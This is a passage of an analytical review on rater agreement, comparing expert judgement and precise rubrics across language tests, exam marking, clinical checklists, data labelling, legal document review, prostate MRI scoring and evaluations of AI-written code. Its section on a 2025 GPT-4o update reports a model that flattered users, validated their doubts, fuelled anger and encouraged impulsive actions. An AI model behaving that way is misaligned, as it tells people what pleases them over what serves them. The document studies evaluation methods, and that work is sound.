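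The teachers then trained by reading the rubric, hearing explanations of the example scores, and practising with feedback after every answer. Afterwards they agreed more with one another and with the reference scores. Further sessions made little difference, although agreement with the reference scores continued to rise somewhat.

The first session suggests that experienced raters can apply a steady standard before they get written criteria. But steady scores aren't necessarily accurate. Agreement with the reference scores rose later, which suggests that the teachers' own standards had not quite matched the test's. Training combined the rubric with examples and feedback, so we can't tell from this study how much of the improvement came from the rubric.

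The question was also less vague than the missing rubric suggests, because teachers can learn a good deal about what the test rewards from hearing one low-scoring answer and one high-scoring answer. The more proficient raters went back to the examples more often and took longer to decide, which doesn't fit the idea that experts judge at once. One result does fit the idea of tacit knowledge. When the teachers reported what they had been thinking while they scored, Davis found no obvious difference between more and less proficient raters in how often they mentioned particular features of the speech.

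Davis had no novices to compare with the teachers. Attali (2016), in *A comparison of newly-trained and experienced raters on a standardized writing assessment*, came closer to testing whether a procedure helps newcomers catch up. People with little or no rating experience took training in essay scoring, and the 14 who passed an accuracy threshold went on to score more essays. Their scores were about as reliable and valid as those of 16 raters with extensive experience. The model predicts this if training raises a novice's *a* almost to the expert's level. But the threshold removed the less accurate trainees, so the result reflects selection as well as training. Nobody in the study scored essays on a vaguer question, so we can't tell from it how large the gap would otherwise have been.

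### How examiners reach a mark

A level examinations, which most UK students take at 18, come with mark schemes of a page or more for each essay question. A principal examiner sets the standard, and the other examiners meet for a day to learn it by marking sample scripts together. In *Marking time*, an Oxford thesis, Elliott investigated what History and English examiners do with this guidance. Elliott recorded five of these meetings, had three examiners think aloud while marking real scripts, and surveyed about 45 examiners the following year.

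Examiners usually reached a mark by comparing a script with others, whether samples from the meeting, scripts they had just marked or an imagined essay of a certain standard. They then used the mark scheme to check or adjust the result. At the meetings, Elliott saw only one examiner describe working through the scheme level by level, as the official model assumes. One of the three examiners who thought aloud looked at her notes for perhaps one essay in ten, mostly when a script was hard to place. In the survey, 39 of 45 agreed that examiners have an idea in their heads of what each level looks like.

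The schemes contained many of the maxims that Dreyfus describes. Examiners had to distinguish work that was "accurate" from work that was "generally accurate" or "mainly accurate". When they asked senior examiners what a term meant, they never got a clear definition. In one History meeting, somebody asked what would count as analysis, and the team leader pointed to some lines of a script where the candidate might be analysing.

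Elliott thinks this vagueness may be useful. Trainers often refused to give firm rules, apparently so that examiners would not rely too much on one sign of quality, and Elliott calls this "productive uncertainty". An exact definition of "limited analysis" might interfere with an examiner's instinctive grasp of it. Polanyi's argument predicts this kind of harm to experts, but Elliott had no comparison group of examiners with sharper definitions. Everyone in the study was also included partly because exam boards had found their marking reliable, meaning close to the senior examiners' marks. The thesis therefore shows that reliable examiners can reach acceptable marks without working through the rules, but less reliable examiners may work the same way.

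These examiners did not supply the whole standard themselves either. They had spent a day arguing about sample scripts, and one wrote in the survey that "the discussion is the standard". The team marking a new English paper argued much more about the wording of the scheme than the other teams did. Elliott suggests this was partly because they had no scripts from earlier years to compare with.

Davis's teachers and Elliott's examiners both learned the standard largely from examples. A loosely worded question can evidently be fairly precise to people who have seen enough marked work. This fits the image-labelling experiment by Rädsch and colleagues, in which pictures of difficult cases helped annotators and longer text did not. It also makes "vague" harder to define in a study of raters. A researcher who compares experts and novices on a loosely worded question may really be comparing people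 who have seen a thousand examples with people who have seen none. Experiments on prostate scans and examination scripts offer a better test because researchers controlled the rules or the markers' experience.

### Checklists and global ratings in clinical examinations

Medical schools often test clinical skill with an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE). Candidates move between stations and perform a task at each, such as interviewing an actor who plays a patient. The examiner may fill in a checklist of specific actions ("asked about sleep"), give global ratings of the performance as a whole, or do both.

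*OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) compared checklists with global ratings on psychiatric interviews. Experienced clinicians did better than trainees on the global ratings but worse on the checklists, probably because they needed fewer questions. On a 20-item checklist, for example, a student who asks about everything might score 16 without recognising the illness, while a psychiatrist who recognises it early and follows it up might score 11.

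Hodges and colleagues compared clinicians with different levels of experience, not expert and novice examiners, so their study does not show that global ratings make better use of an examiner's skill. It does suggest that an exact procedure can measure the wrong property, in this case thoroughness. An examiner who could see that the psychiatrist had conducted an excellent interview would have had nowhere on the checklist to record it. This interpretation assumes that the experienced clinicians really were better. If they had become careless about questions that matter, their checklist scores were correct, and the review of clinical experience by Choudhry and colleagues gives some reason to take that possibility seriously.

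The finding may also be unusual. Wood and Pugh point out that the belief that checklists are insensitive to expertise rests mainly on that one study, which used only two psychiatry stations. They examined 27 stations from three rounds of an OSCE for doctors in their first four years of specialist training in internal medicine. There was only one station where global ratings rose with training and checklist scores did not. Both rose equally at 13 stations.

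This is good evidence that checklists can detect growing skill in most tasks of this kind. It doesn't quite settle the dispute, because Wood and Pugh studied only trainees. If doctors start skipping the listed questions only after years of practice, an examination for trainees wouldn't show it. Psychiatric interviews might also be a special case, since they leave a clinician more freedom over what to ask than many physical examinations do. Still, Hodges and colleagues' two stations aren't enough to show that checklists generally penalise experts.

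### Code that passes the tests

Automated tests give software developers a very precise procedure for judging code, and running them requires no expertise. The alternative is to ask a maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes enter a shared project. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has compared the two methods twice.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) reports on an AI agent, built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent passed all the human developers' tests in 38% of its attempts. METR staff then reviewed 15 of its submissions and judged that none was ready to merge into the project without changes. Four of the 15 had passed every test, but all four included too few tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one didn't do its main job properly. The reviewers estimated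 that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of these four.

METR's reviewers also had a fairly specific rubric, although the paper's title contrasts algorithmic with "holistic" evaluation. They scored each of five named kinds of fault as present or absent, so the result is weaker evidence than it first seems that skilled overall judgement beats exact rules. The tests had mainly checked whether the code worked, while the reviewers assessed whether it was ready to merge. The reviewers found the faults by answering more specific questions, and a program could have answered some of these, such as whether the formatting followed the project's rules.

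The follow-up gave the reviewers much more freedom. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 AI-written code changes (pull requests, or PRs). The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark that scores changes with automated tests. The maintainers did not know who or what had written each change. METR asked them to review each one much as they normally would and give the main reason for any rejection. About half of the changes that had passed the tests would not have been merged, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency among the maintainers.

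That adjustment was necessary because the maintainers accepted only 68% of 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged. METR divided the AI systems' acceptance rates by this figure, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. The calculation treats 68% as the best any author could expect from these reviewers. However, some of the rejected human changes may have been poor by current standards, and the maintainers did not have their usual automatic checks.

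Here the maintainers supplied part of the standard themselves. METR did not tell them how much untidiness to tolerate or which local conventions mattered, and they rejected many changes for poor code quality. But maintainers regularly decide whether to merge changes and have to live with the consequences, so "Would you merge this?" gave them a fairly precise target, even though the procedure for judging was loose. METR did not put the same question to less experienced programmers, so we don't know how much of the maintainers' performance depended on their expertise. The five models also date from 2025 or earlier, and maintainers might well accept more of a current model's work.

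A more precise question would have caught some of these faults. Some changes did not fix the reported problem or broke other code, and more thorough tests could in principle detect both failures. Complaints about verbose or awkward code are harder to turn into a test. A project can set a maximum length for a function, but a developer can meet that limit by splitting one clumsy function into three.

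Adding more tests would not necessarily make the evaluation better, either. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that some tests in the original SWE-bench were so specific that they could reject correct fixes. Some also accepted only one of several reasonable interpretations of the task description. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* says such problems arise because developers write these tests to check one particular change, not to define every acceptable solution. In 2024, OpenAI had expert software engineers review 1,699 of the problems and filter them. The engineers used their expertise to choose better questions, which a program could then use thousands of times. The filtering seems to have worked reasonably well at preventing the rejection of correct fixes, since METR's maintainers found that the tests had rejected a valid change on only one of the 27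 tasks they checked for this.

### The unease about GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it was too sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what happened before the release.

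OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update, which include tests of mathematics, coding and personality, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Expert testers also spent time talking to the model, which the company informally calls "vibe checks". These testers were experienced model designers who knew the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, but OpenAI left much of the assessment to their judgement and taste. Some of them reported that the model felt "slightly off". OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was overruling the vibe checks on the basis of the automated evaluations and user trials.

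The episode is some evidence that experts can notice a fault nobody has asked them about, but it also shows that such a warning can be of limited use. The testers did not explicitly identify sycophancy during their hands-on testing, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. A colleague who heard that the model felt slightly off would not have known what to fix or how serious the problem was. The users were not necessarily worse judges of the same thing, because a thumbs-up may just mean that someone enjoyed the reply, and people often enjoy agreement. The testers and users differed in what they were judging as well as in skill, so we can learn little from their disagreement about the value of expertise on a vague question.

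A more precise question would probably have caught this fault. Testers could have presented the model with a user who had a bad plan and asked, "Does it encourage the plan because the user wants encouragement?" Many non-experts could answer that. OpenAI already knew enough to write such a question, because its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time and the Model Spec explicitly discouraged it. But its release process had no sycophancy evaluation, and the company began adding one after withdrawing the update.

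The right question is easier to write after the fault has appeared. Before the release, sycophancy was one of many possible faults, but OpenAI could have inferred from the testers' unease that its existing questions were missing something. The company has since promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to block releases because of qualitative evidence, even when user trials look good.

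The weight such a warning deserves depends on how often testers feel uneasy about good updates, and OpenAI gives no figures on this. Suppose 10 updates in 100 are bad, and testers feel uneasy about 60% of the bad ones and 20% of the good ones. They would raise 6 justified warnings and 18 false alarms. A company that blocked every update that drew a warning would stop three good ones for each bad one. It could instead spend a day or two finding out what the testers had noticed and then write a question about it.

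## The view that some disagreement is neither vagueness nor lack of skill

On a third view, raters can understand a question, know their subject and still disagree, because the answer depends on how they weigh different harms or pieces of evidence. The first two views differ about where the standard should come from, but both require one, so when two raters disagree, at least one has misread the question or made a mistake. People who hold the third view think that better wording and better raters would not remove disagreement about how to weigh harms or evidence, and that this disagreement is worth recording.

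### How competent raters can reach different answers

Suppose a chatbot tells patients with a certain kind of pain to wait three days before seeing a doctor. A hospital asks two doctors whether the chatbot should have told them to come in at once. Both doctors think 2 in 100 such patients have a serious illness, so bringing in 100 patients would catch 2 serious cases early and cause 98 needless visits. One doctor thinks a delayed serious case is as bad as 100 needless visits. For her, catching two cases early is worth 200 needless visits, more than the 98 it would take, so she concludes that the chatbot was wrong. The other doctor thinks a delayed case is as bad as 30 needless visits. For him, catching both early is worth only 60, so he concludes that the chatbot was right.

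A doctor who thinks one delayed case is as bad as k needless visits will want patients to come in when the chance of serious illness exceeds 1/(1 + k). This threshold is about 1% for the first doctor and 3.2% for the second. More medical training might improve their estimate of 2%, but it would not determine what k should be.

Doctors can also weigh evidence differently. If studies of this kind of pain conflict, one doctor may trust a study of hospital patients and estimate 2%, while another trusts a study of patients at home and estimates 0.5%. Better data would show which estimate is closer to the true figure, but until then the two can disagree without either being careless or ignorant.

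Someone who believes in precise wording could object that "should" is vague. If the hospital asked whether patients should come in, given that one delayed case is as bad as 50 needless visits, the first two doctors would agree. That clarifies the original question if the hospital already had a policy on delayed diagnoses and forgot to mention it. But if it wanted the doctors' advice on what the policy should be, the new question leaves out the part it most needed help with.

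Most of the debate about this view concerns the labelling of data for machine learning. *Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015) argues that disagreement among annotators often reflects real ambiguity in the material, so reducing their answers to a single "true" label loses information. It lists seven "myths" of annotation, including that detailed guidelines help and that experts are better. *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) similarly argues that some variation is genuine, because people disagree, the judgement is subjective or several answers are plausible. Annotation projects usually try to minimise variation because they assume each item has one correct label.

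These arguments show that disagreement can be genuine, but not how often it is. A tired rater and a rater with unusual values can give the same label. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) therefore does not start by classifying variation as signal or noise.

### Recording raters' views or enforcing one standard

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) argues that people who collect labels should decide in advance how to treat disagreement among raters. A sociologist studying what people find hateful needs descriptive annotation, in which raters give their own views and the researcher keeps the differences. A social media company enforcing a content policy needs prescriptive annotation, in which the researcher writes down one standard and raters apply it whether or not they share it. Many datasets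 follow neither approach, and Röttger and colleagues think these are of little use for either purpose.

In an experiment to show the difference, three groups of 20 crowd workers labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Fleiss' kappa is a version of kappa for more than two raters.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | 73.9% | 0.20 |
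| Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? (detailed criteria) | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? (short definition) | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Ordinary people can apparently set aside their own views and apply someone else's standard if it is detailed enough. The short definition required a post to be abusive and aimed at a protected group. Raters who had only this definition agreed with each other no more than raters who gave their personal views, and the posts that raters disagreed on did not differ systematically between the two groups.

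People probably disagreed more in the experiment than they normally would, because Röttger and colleagues chose posts on which earlier raters had split two to one. The experiment also doesn't show why people disagreed. A kappa of 0.20 could result from different values, different ideas of what "hateful" means, or haste.

The kind of annotation affects what expertise can contribute. A rater who reports a personal feeling is the best authority on it, so an expert has no advantage, and the raters need to represent the people whose views the researcher wants. Röttger and colleagues note that this may take dozens or hundreds of raters per item. A rater who applies a written standard can do so well or badly, so skill may help. Professional judgement falls somewhere between the two. A hospital asks psychiatrists for their own opinions because it expects those opinions to be better informed than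 other people's.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot replies to invented users with problems such as suicidal thoughts, delusions and ADHD. The psychiatrists used eight scales from 1 to 5, with a written description of every score. Before starting, they spent 90 minutes reviewing the scales, rating practice examples and discussing their differences.

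They still disagreed a great deal. The intraclass correlation for a single rater counts as poor on every measure, ranging from 0.087 for whether a reply made the chatbot's limits clear to 0.295 for active listening.

In interviews, the psychiatrists described different priorities. Rater A first asked whether a reply could hurt someone. Rater B cared most about whether it would encourage the user to seek help, since a safe but cold reply might make the user close the chat. Rater C emphasised the user's culture and circumstances, which a chatbot often has no information about. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the three applied coherent but incompatible clinical philosophies. They doubt that more calibration would have helped, and warn that an average of the three scores may not reflect any rater's judgement.

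The raters disagreed most clearly about the chatbot's limits, scored under "boundaries and ethical disclaimers". Rater C gave 332 of the 360 replies a score of 2, including 163 of the 170 replies that Rater A scored 4. Random error could hardly produce this pattern. Rater C explained that a reply had to remind the user explicitly that it came from an AI and not a professional to get a high score. Rater A was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

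The scale probably caused part of this disagreement, which Jafari and colleagues treat as a conflict of values. A 2 meant "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", while a 4 meant that the reply stated its role clearly and recommended professional care when warranted. A reply with no disclaimer and no diagnosis that recommends seeing a doctor fits half of each description. Rater C seems to have based the score on the missing disclaimer, and Rater A on the recommendation. If the psychiatrists had rated the disclaimer and the recommendation separately, they would probably have agreed much more. The interviews suggest that they would still have disagreed about whether a chatbot ought to give the disclaimer every time.

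Missing information may explain some of the other disagreements. Rater B pointed out that the psychiatrists had to imagine the person receiving each reply and might imagine different people. A short description of the user would have removed this source of disagreement without anyone changing their clinical philosophy.

The statistics also make the conflict look somewhat deeper than it is. Krippendorff's alpha for the boundaries scale was −0.203, which Jafari and colleagues interpret as some raters scoring high when others scored low. But a consistent difference in strictness can also make alpha negative. If one rater gave every reply a 2 and another gave every reply a 4, alpha would be close to −1, even though they never disagreed about which of two replies was better. Most replies scored well on the two harm scales, which by itself lowers an intraclass correlation.

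Jafari and colleagues' description of Rater C's outlook is also not entirely accurate. They say that C considered the replies more harmful than the other raters did, since C gave the highest harm scores. But a 5 on the printed scale means no foreseeable harm, so C apparently considered them the least harmful. A rater can consistently think that a reply is safe and that it should have carried a disclaimer, but this is a different philosophy from the one the paper attributes to C.

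The best evidence of a real difference in values may be that the psychiatrists disagreed more about the most dangerous topics. Their scores were on average 0.60 points from their shared mean on replies about suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.46 on ADHD. How firmly a chatbot should push a suicidal user towards emergency help depends on how one weighs the danger of doing too little against the danger of driving the user away, like k in the example of the two doctors. But the 0.14-point gap is small, and the psychiatrists rated each reply only once, so we don't know how much their own scores would have varied if they had rated the replies again.

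### Whether experts know their own standards

Interviews are good evidence about a disagreement only if experts can say why they gave their scores. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, give some reason to doubt that they can. Nine experts in language technology and the IT industry scored business proposals on six qualities, including technical validity, market size and innovativeness, and later filled in a questionnaire about their background and the criteria they had used. Lin and colleagues edited a small language model to imitate each expert, using the expert's background either alone or with the criteria.

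Adding the criteria made the model worse at predicting the scores of seven of the nine experts. In the most extreme case, the share of scores it predicted exactly fell from 32% to 18%. If the experts had described their standards accurately, the descriptions should have helped. Lin and colleagues suggest that the experts relied partly on tacit knowledge, as Polanyi would have predicted, or that they rationalised their scores afterwards.

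The model may also have been bad at using the criteria. It was Llama 3.1 8B, which is small and old by current standards. Even with the background alone, it matched no expert's scores more than 39% of the time. A human colleague who read the same criteria might have predicted the scores much better.

Lin and colleagues also had experts rescore some proposals about three months later. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, while 25% fell by a point and 37.5% rose by a point. These percentages are all multiples of one eighth, so the sample may have been as small as eight scores. But if experts often change their own scores by a point, a one-point difference between two experts on a single proposal is weak evidence that their values differ. Steady differences over hundreds of items, like the one between Raters A and C, are much harder to explain by such inconsistency.

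### Detailed instructions that lowered agreement

Röttger and colleagues' detailed criteria greatly increased agreement, but detailed instructions can also reduce it. *Disambiguating sentiment annotation* (Äyräväinen, Hinds and colleagues, 2025) introduced AmbiSent, a dataset of 252 sentences, many open to more than one interpretation. For example, "England lost to France" is bad news only for some readers. Two groups of 53 crowd workers labelled every sentence as positive, negative, mixed or neutral. One group received a few lines of instructions with two examples, while the other received a definition of sentiment, three examples of each label and rules for nine kinds of sentence. A week later, everyone labelled 72 of them again.

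| | Minimal instructions | Detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters (alpha) | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Average match with the intended label | 67% | 70% |
| Majority vote's match with the intended label | 79% | 86% |
| Same label a week later | 80% | 77% |

Äyräväinen and colleagues expected the detailed instructions to increase agreement, both between raters and within each rater. Instead, agreement between raters fell significantly, though the labels were slightly closer to the intended ones.

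Sentences that expressed two conflicting feelings explain much of this. Under the detailed rules, raters had to choose the stronger feeling, so "The food was excellent, although the service was slow" counted as positive. Where the rules required "positive" or "negative", more than 90% of the group with minimal instructions chose "mixed". In the group with detailed instructions, about 50% still chose "mixed" and about 40% followed the rule. Two randomly chosen raters would therefore agree at least 81% of the time in the first group and about 41% in the second, although the second group chose the required label much more often.

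Nobody had told the first group the rule, and "mixed" is a sensible description of such a sentence, so they hadn't misunderstood anything. Some people in the second group missed the rule or found the strength of the feelings hard to judge, while others preferred their own intuition. One rater remembered being told that "England lost to France" was negative, but labelled similar sentences neutral because they stated facts rather than opinions. This rater understood the instructions and rejected them, so clearer wording would not have helped.

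The repeated labels give a rough idea of how much disagreement was just inconsistency. If the four labels were about equally common, an alpha of 0.59 means that two raters with minimal instructions chose the same label about 0.25 + 0.59 × 0.75 = 69% of the time and disagreed on the other 31% of sentences. Raters disagreed with their own earlier labels on 20%, so roughly two thirds of the disagreement would have occurred even if everyone shared the same tendencies. The true share could be higher, since people may have remembered some of their first answers.

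### Lawyers reading the same documents

In American civil lawsuits, each side can request relevant documents from the other. Teams of reviewers, often junior lawyers, read thousands of emails and files and decide which ones the request covers. Barnett and Godjevac found that seven teams reviewing the same 28,000 documents all agreed on only 43% of them. Occasional mistakes could produce this much disagreement even if the teams shared an idea of relevance. If each team had been right 89% of the time and made its mistakes independently, all seven would have agreed on about 44% of the documents.

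Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Inconsistent Assessment of Responsiveness in E-Discovery*, investigated whether such disagreements were differences of opinion or mistakes. They used decisions from a 2009 research competition, in which law students and contract lawyers had judged 49,285 documents against seven requests. Competing teams could appeal a decision to the senior lawyer who had defined relevance for that request. The senior lawyers overturned 2,652 decisions, or 89% of those appealed.

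Grossman and Cormack examined a sample of these documents and concluded that only about 5% were borderline, though they had expected most to be. The senior lawyer was clearly right in nearly 90% of cases and clearly wrong in about 5%. One reviewer, for example, had rejected an email asking a colleague for $80 in fantasy football dues, although the reviewers were looking for documents about fantasy football.

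This is strong evidence against assuming that disagreement among trained people usually reflects different values. But Grossman and Cormack acknowledge that they were not independent judges. Both had been involved in the competition, and Grossman had been the senior lawyer for one of the requests. A person can also be certain of an answer that another competent person would reject, as Raters A and C might have been about the chatbot's disclaimers. For example, one of the "clearly" relevant emails was from someone who would be "shredding 'till 11am". The request concerned the destruction of documents, but "shredding" is also slang for snowboarding.

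A small test showed that even the person who set the standard sometimes applied it inconsistently. Grossman reviewed ten documents again without seeing her earlier rulings, all of which Cormack had disagreed with or found arguable. She reversed three rulings, called two documents arguable and confirmed five rulings. Because these were the most doubtful rulings, we can't infer from them how often she was wrong overall.

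Legal review also leaves little room for legitimate disagreement, because the senior lawyer decides what counts as relevant. Webber (2012), in *Do detailed instructions improve assessor agreement?*, points out that a reviewer who departs from the senior lawyer's view is wrong. Röttger and colleagues would call this task prescriptive. The psychiatrists had no one in the senior lawyer's position to decide what a chatbot should say, so Grossman and Cormack's result may not apply to them.

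Webber tested whether fuller instructions would help reviewers apply the senior lawyer's standard. Two high-school interns judged documents against the request about document destruction. For some documents they had only the one-sentence request, and for others they had five pages of guidelines by the senior lawyer, with criteria and examples. The kappa between the interns was 0.519 with the request alone and 0.528 with the guidelines. With the guidelines, one intern came closer to the official rulings and the other moved further away, but neither change was significant. *Effect of written instructions on assessor agreement* (Webber, Toth and Desamito, 2012) likewise reports no significant increase in agreement.

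Webber designed the experiment to detect a rise in kappa of about 0.23, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. It also covered only one request and one set of guidelines. But if unclear wording had been the main cause of the interns' disagreements, five pages of explanation would probably have made more difference.

Legal training did not seem to matter much either. Wang and Soergel (2010), in *A user study of relevance judgments for E-discovery*, had four law students and four library science students judge 100 documents for each of four requests, and the law students were no more reliable. With the guidelines, Webber's interns agreed with the senior lawyer's rulings at kappas of 0.555 and 0.637, compared with 0.320 for the legally trained reviewers in the competition. But half of the interns' documents were relevant, which by itself tends to raise kappa. The interns also seem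 to have been Webber's co-authors, so they may have taken more care than reviewers who work through documents all day.

These groups are too small to show that legal expertise never helps, and some requests are more technical than others. But recognising that an email is about fantasy football depends more on attention than on legal knowledge. On such a task, a lawyer would have little advantage even if the question were as clear as possible.

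### How to separate error, misreading and real difference

A researcher can learn a good deal by following up a sample of disagreements with a second rating, a request for reasons and a discussion, because the results of each differ with the source of the disagreement.

| Source of disagreement | When the rater judges the item again | When the raters give reasons | When they settle the wording and confer |
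|---|---|---|---|
| Careless slip | The answer often changes | The rater notices the mistake | It disappears |
| Misreading | The answer usually stays | They describe different questions | It disappears |
| Gap in knowledge | The answer usually stays | One relies on a false belief | It disappears if the rater accepts a correction |
| Different values | The answer usually stays | They accept the same facts but weigh them differently | It remains |

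Raters should judge the items again after several weeks, before discussing them and without seeing their earlier answers. The set should include items on which they originally agreed. If raters disagree with themselves about as often as with one another, there is little sign of a stable difference between them. But a stable difference can still come from a mistake, since a doctor who misremembers the maximum dose will give the same wrong answer every time.

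The raters should then give their reasons separately, so they cannot copy each other. If they are applying written guidelines, they can also state which rule they used for each item, as *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) recommends. Two raters who cite different rules for the same item have probably understood the task differently. Lin and colleagues' results are a reason to treat longer explanations with some caution, since experts may describe a standard they did not use.

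Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease (*In Search of Ambiguity*) have crowd workers look for examples that the instructions leave unclear. The person who commissioned the work decides how to label some of these examples, and the decisions become part of the instructions before the main labelling begins. Agreement may then rise because the instructions are clearer, or because the commissioner has ruled on a question of values. Asking raters both to follow the ruling and to say whether they think it is right helps to distinguish these two causes.

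Discussion can hide a disagreement without resolving it. At the end of Webber's experiment, the interns reviewed their documents again together, and their kappa with each other rose to 0.992 for one batch and 0.950 for the other. But their kappas with the official rulings were still only 0.665 to 0.686. One intern's agreement with those rulings had risen substantially while the other's had barely changed, and Webber suspects that one had been drawn towards the other's view. Jafari and colleagues likewise worry that long calibration sessions measure conformity. Raters should therefore record a private answer after the discussion and be free to leave a disagreement unresolved.

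Another useful check is to ask each rater to predict the other's score. If Rater A can predict that Rater C will give a reply a 2, and can explain why, A has understood C's standard. Any remaining disagreement is about whether that standard is right.

Suppose two doctors rate 100 chatbot answers for a hospital and disagree about 30. When they judge them again a month later, 12 of the disagreements turn out to have been slips. In another 8, one doctor was checking the single dose and the other the daily total, and they agree once the hospital says which it meant. In 4, one doctor had the licensed limit wrong and accepts the correction. They still disagree about the last 6, and each can explain the other's position. Some of these may be mistakes that neither doctor can prove, but the hospital has little to gain from hiring a third doctor to break the tie. It can decide how many needless visits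 it would accept to avoid one delayed diagnosis and put that number in the question, or it can keep both ratings.

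## Experiments in reading scans and marking examinations

Ratings of scans and exam scripts can often be checked, because a pathologist can examine the tissue and a chief examiner can mark the script. Raters in both fields also differ widely in experience, and researchers have tried several kinds of instructions. Experiments in these fields therefore come closer than most to the two-by-two table of experts and novices under vague and precise wording. But nearly all of them vary the rating procedure and keep the question raters must answer the same. A radiologist looking at a shadow on a prostate scan has to judge how likely it is to be cancer, whether the score comes from a set of criteria or an overall impression. A marker has to give the mark that the chief examiner would give, however long the mark scheme is.

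This makes the experiments a fair test of whether detailed rules can replace experience. If experts already apply a standard of their own, detailed rules should help novices most and shrink the experts' lead. If expertise helps only when the instructions are exact, the rules should widen that lead. Neither result would settle whether experts' skill is wasted when the question is vague.

### Two ways to score a prostate scan

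A prostate MRI produces several kinds of image. T2-weighted images show the gland's anatomy, diffusion-weighted images show how freely water moves through the tissue, and contrast-enhanced images show how quickly an injected dye arrives. A lesion can look suspicious on one kind of image and normal on another, so the radiologist has to weigh the images against each other.

With the Likert score, the radiologist rates each lesion by overall impression, from 1 (definitely benign) to 5 (definitely malignant). Rouvière, Dagonneau and colleagues (2017) point out in *Diagnostic value and relative weight of sequence-specific magnetic resonance features* that this score has no specific criteria and so relies heavily on the reader's experience.

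The alternative is the Prostate Imaging Reporting and Data System (PI-RADS), which the European Society of Urogenital Radiology endorsed in 2012. In the original version, the radiologist scores each of three kinds of image from 1 to 5 against fixed criteria and adds up the scores. A lesion that scores 5 for diffusion, 3 for T2 and 2 for contrast gets 10 out of 15, wherever it lies. Version 2, from 2015, gives most of the weight to diffusion in the peripheral zone, the outer part of the gland, and to T2 in the transition zone further in. Experts based both versions on their own opinion, not on a large set of scans with known outcomes.

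Radiologists often expect the fixed criteria to help beginners. *Diagnostic Ability of Dynamic Contrast-Enhanced Magnetic Resonance Imaging for Prostate Cancer*, a review of earlier studies, repeats the suggestion that PI-RADS may be easier for less experienced readers because it gives them a framework, whereas subjective scoring requires experience.

Rosenkrantz, Lim and colleagues (2013) compared the two scales by having three radiologists, with 6, 4 and 1 years of experience, each score 18 regions of the prostate in 55 patients. They measured agreement with the concordance correlation coefficient, which is 1 when two readers give identical scores and falls when they rank the regions differently or when one is consistently stricter. In the peripheral zone, the choice of scale made little difference. The coefficient there was between 0.61 and 0.68 for the two more experienced readers, and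 between 0.47 and 0.54 when either was paired with the least experienced reader. In the transition zone, agreement was lower and differed between the scales.

| Agreement in the transition zone | The two experienced readers | Each of them with the least experienced reader |
|---|---|---|
| Likert (overall impression) | 0.519 | 0.287 to 0.400 |
| PI-RADS (fixed criteria) | 0.376 | 0.094 to 0.283 |

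The PI-RADS criteria did not bring the least experienced reader closer to the others. Replacing an experienced reader in a pair with the least experienced one lowered agreement by 0.12 to 0.23 on the Likert scale and by 0.09 to 0.28 on PI-RADS, and three readers are too few to distinguish those ranges. All three readers agreed less with one another when they used PI-RADS, possibly because it requires three separate judgements, and they could differ on each. These figures measure only agreement, so they can't show which readers were right.

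### The same readers with and without fixed criteria

*Characterization of prostate lesions as benign or malignant at multiparametric MR imaging* (2014) best fills the table. Two senior readers and one junior reader scored lesions in 215 patients who later had the prostate removed, so the researchers could compare each score with the tissue. They report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a reader gave a randomly chosen malignant lesion a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

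| AUC | Likert | PI-RADS |
|---|---|---|
| Senior reader 1 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Senior reader 2 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Junior reader | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Average senior advantage | 0.035 | 0.005 |

The interaction is 0.005 − 0.035 = −0.03, so the seniors' small lead nearly disappeared under the fixed criteria. This fits the view that experts bring their own standard, but the lead shrank because the seniors did worse under the criteria. The junior reader also did significantly worse with the criteria than on overall impression. Perhaps the criteria left out things that all three readers noticed, much as the psychiatric checklist in the study by Hodges and colleagues missed what experienced clinicians did well. The original PI-RADS also had the known flaw of counting all three kinds of image equally.

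The interaction comes entirely from senior reader 2, because the junior matched senior reader 1 on both scales. It isn't clear that reader 2 had much experience. Rouvière and colleagues, who seem to have used a later and larger version of the same database, had two senior readers with 11 years and 1 year of experience when the database began in 2008. If they are the same people, the best Likert scores probably came from the less experienced senior. The readers also always used the Likert score before PI-RADS, and the junior read the cases retrospectively, so the conditions were not quite equal for the two scales or for all the readers.

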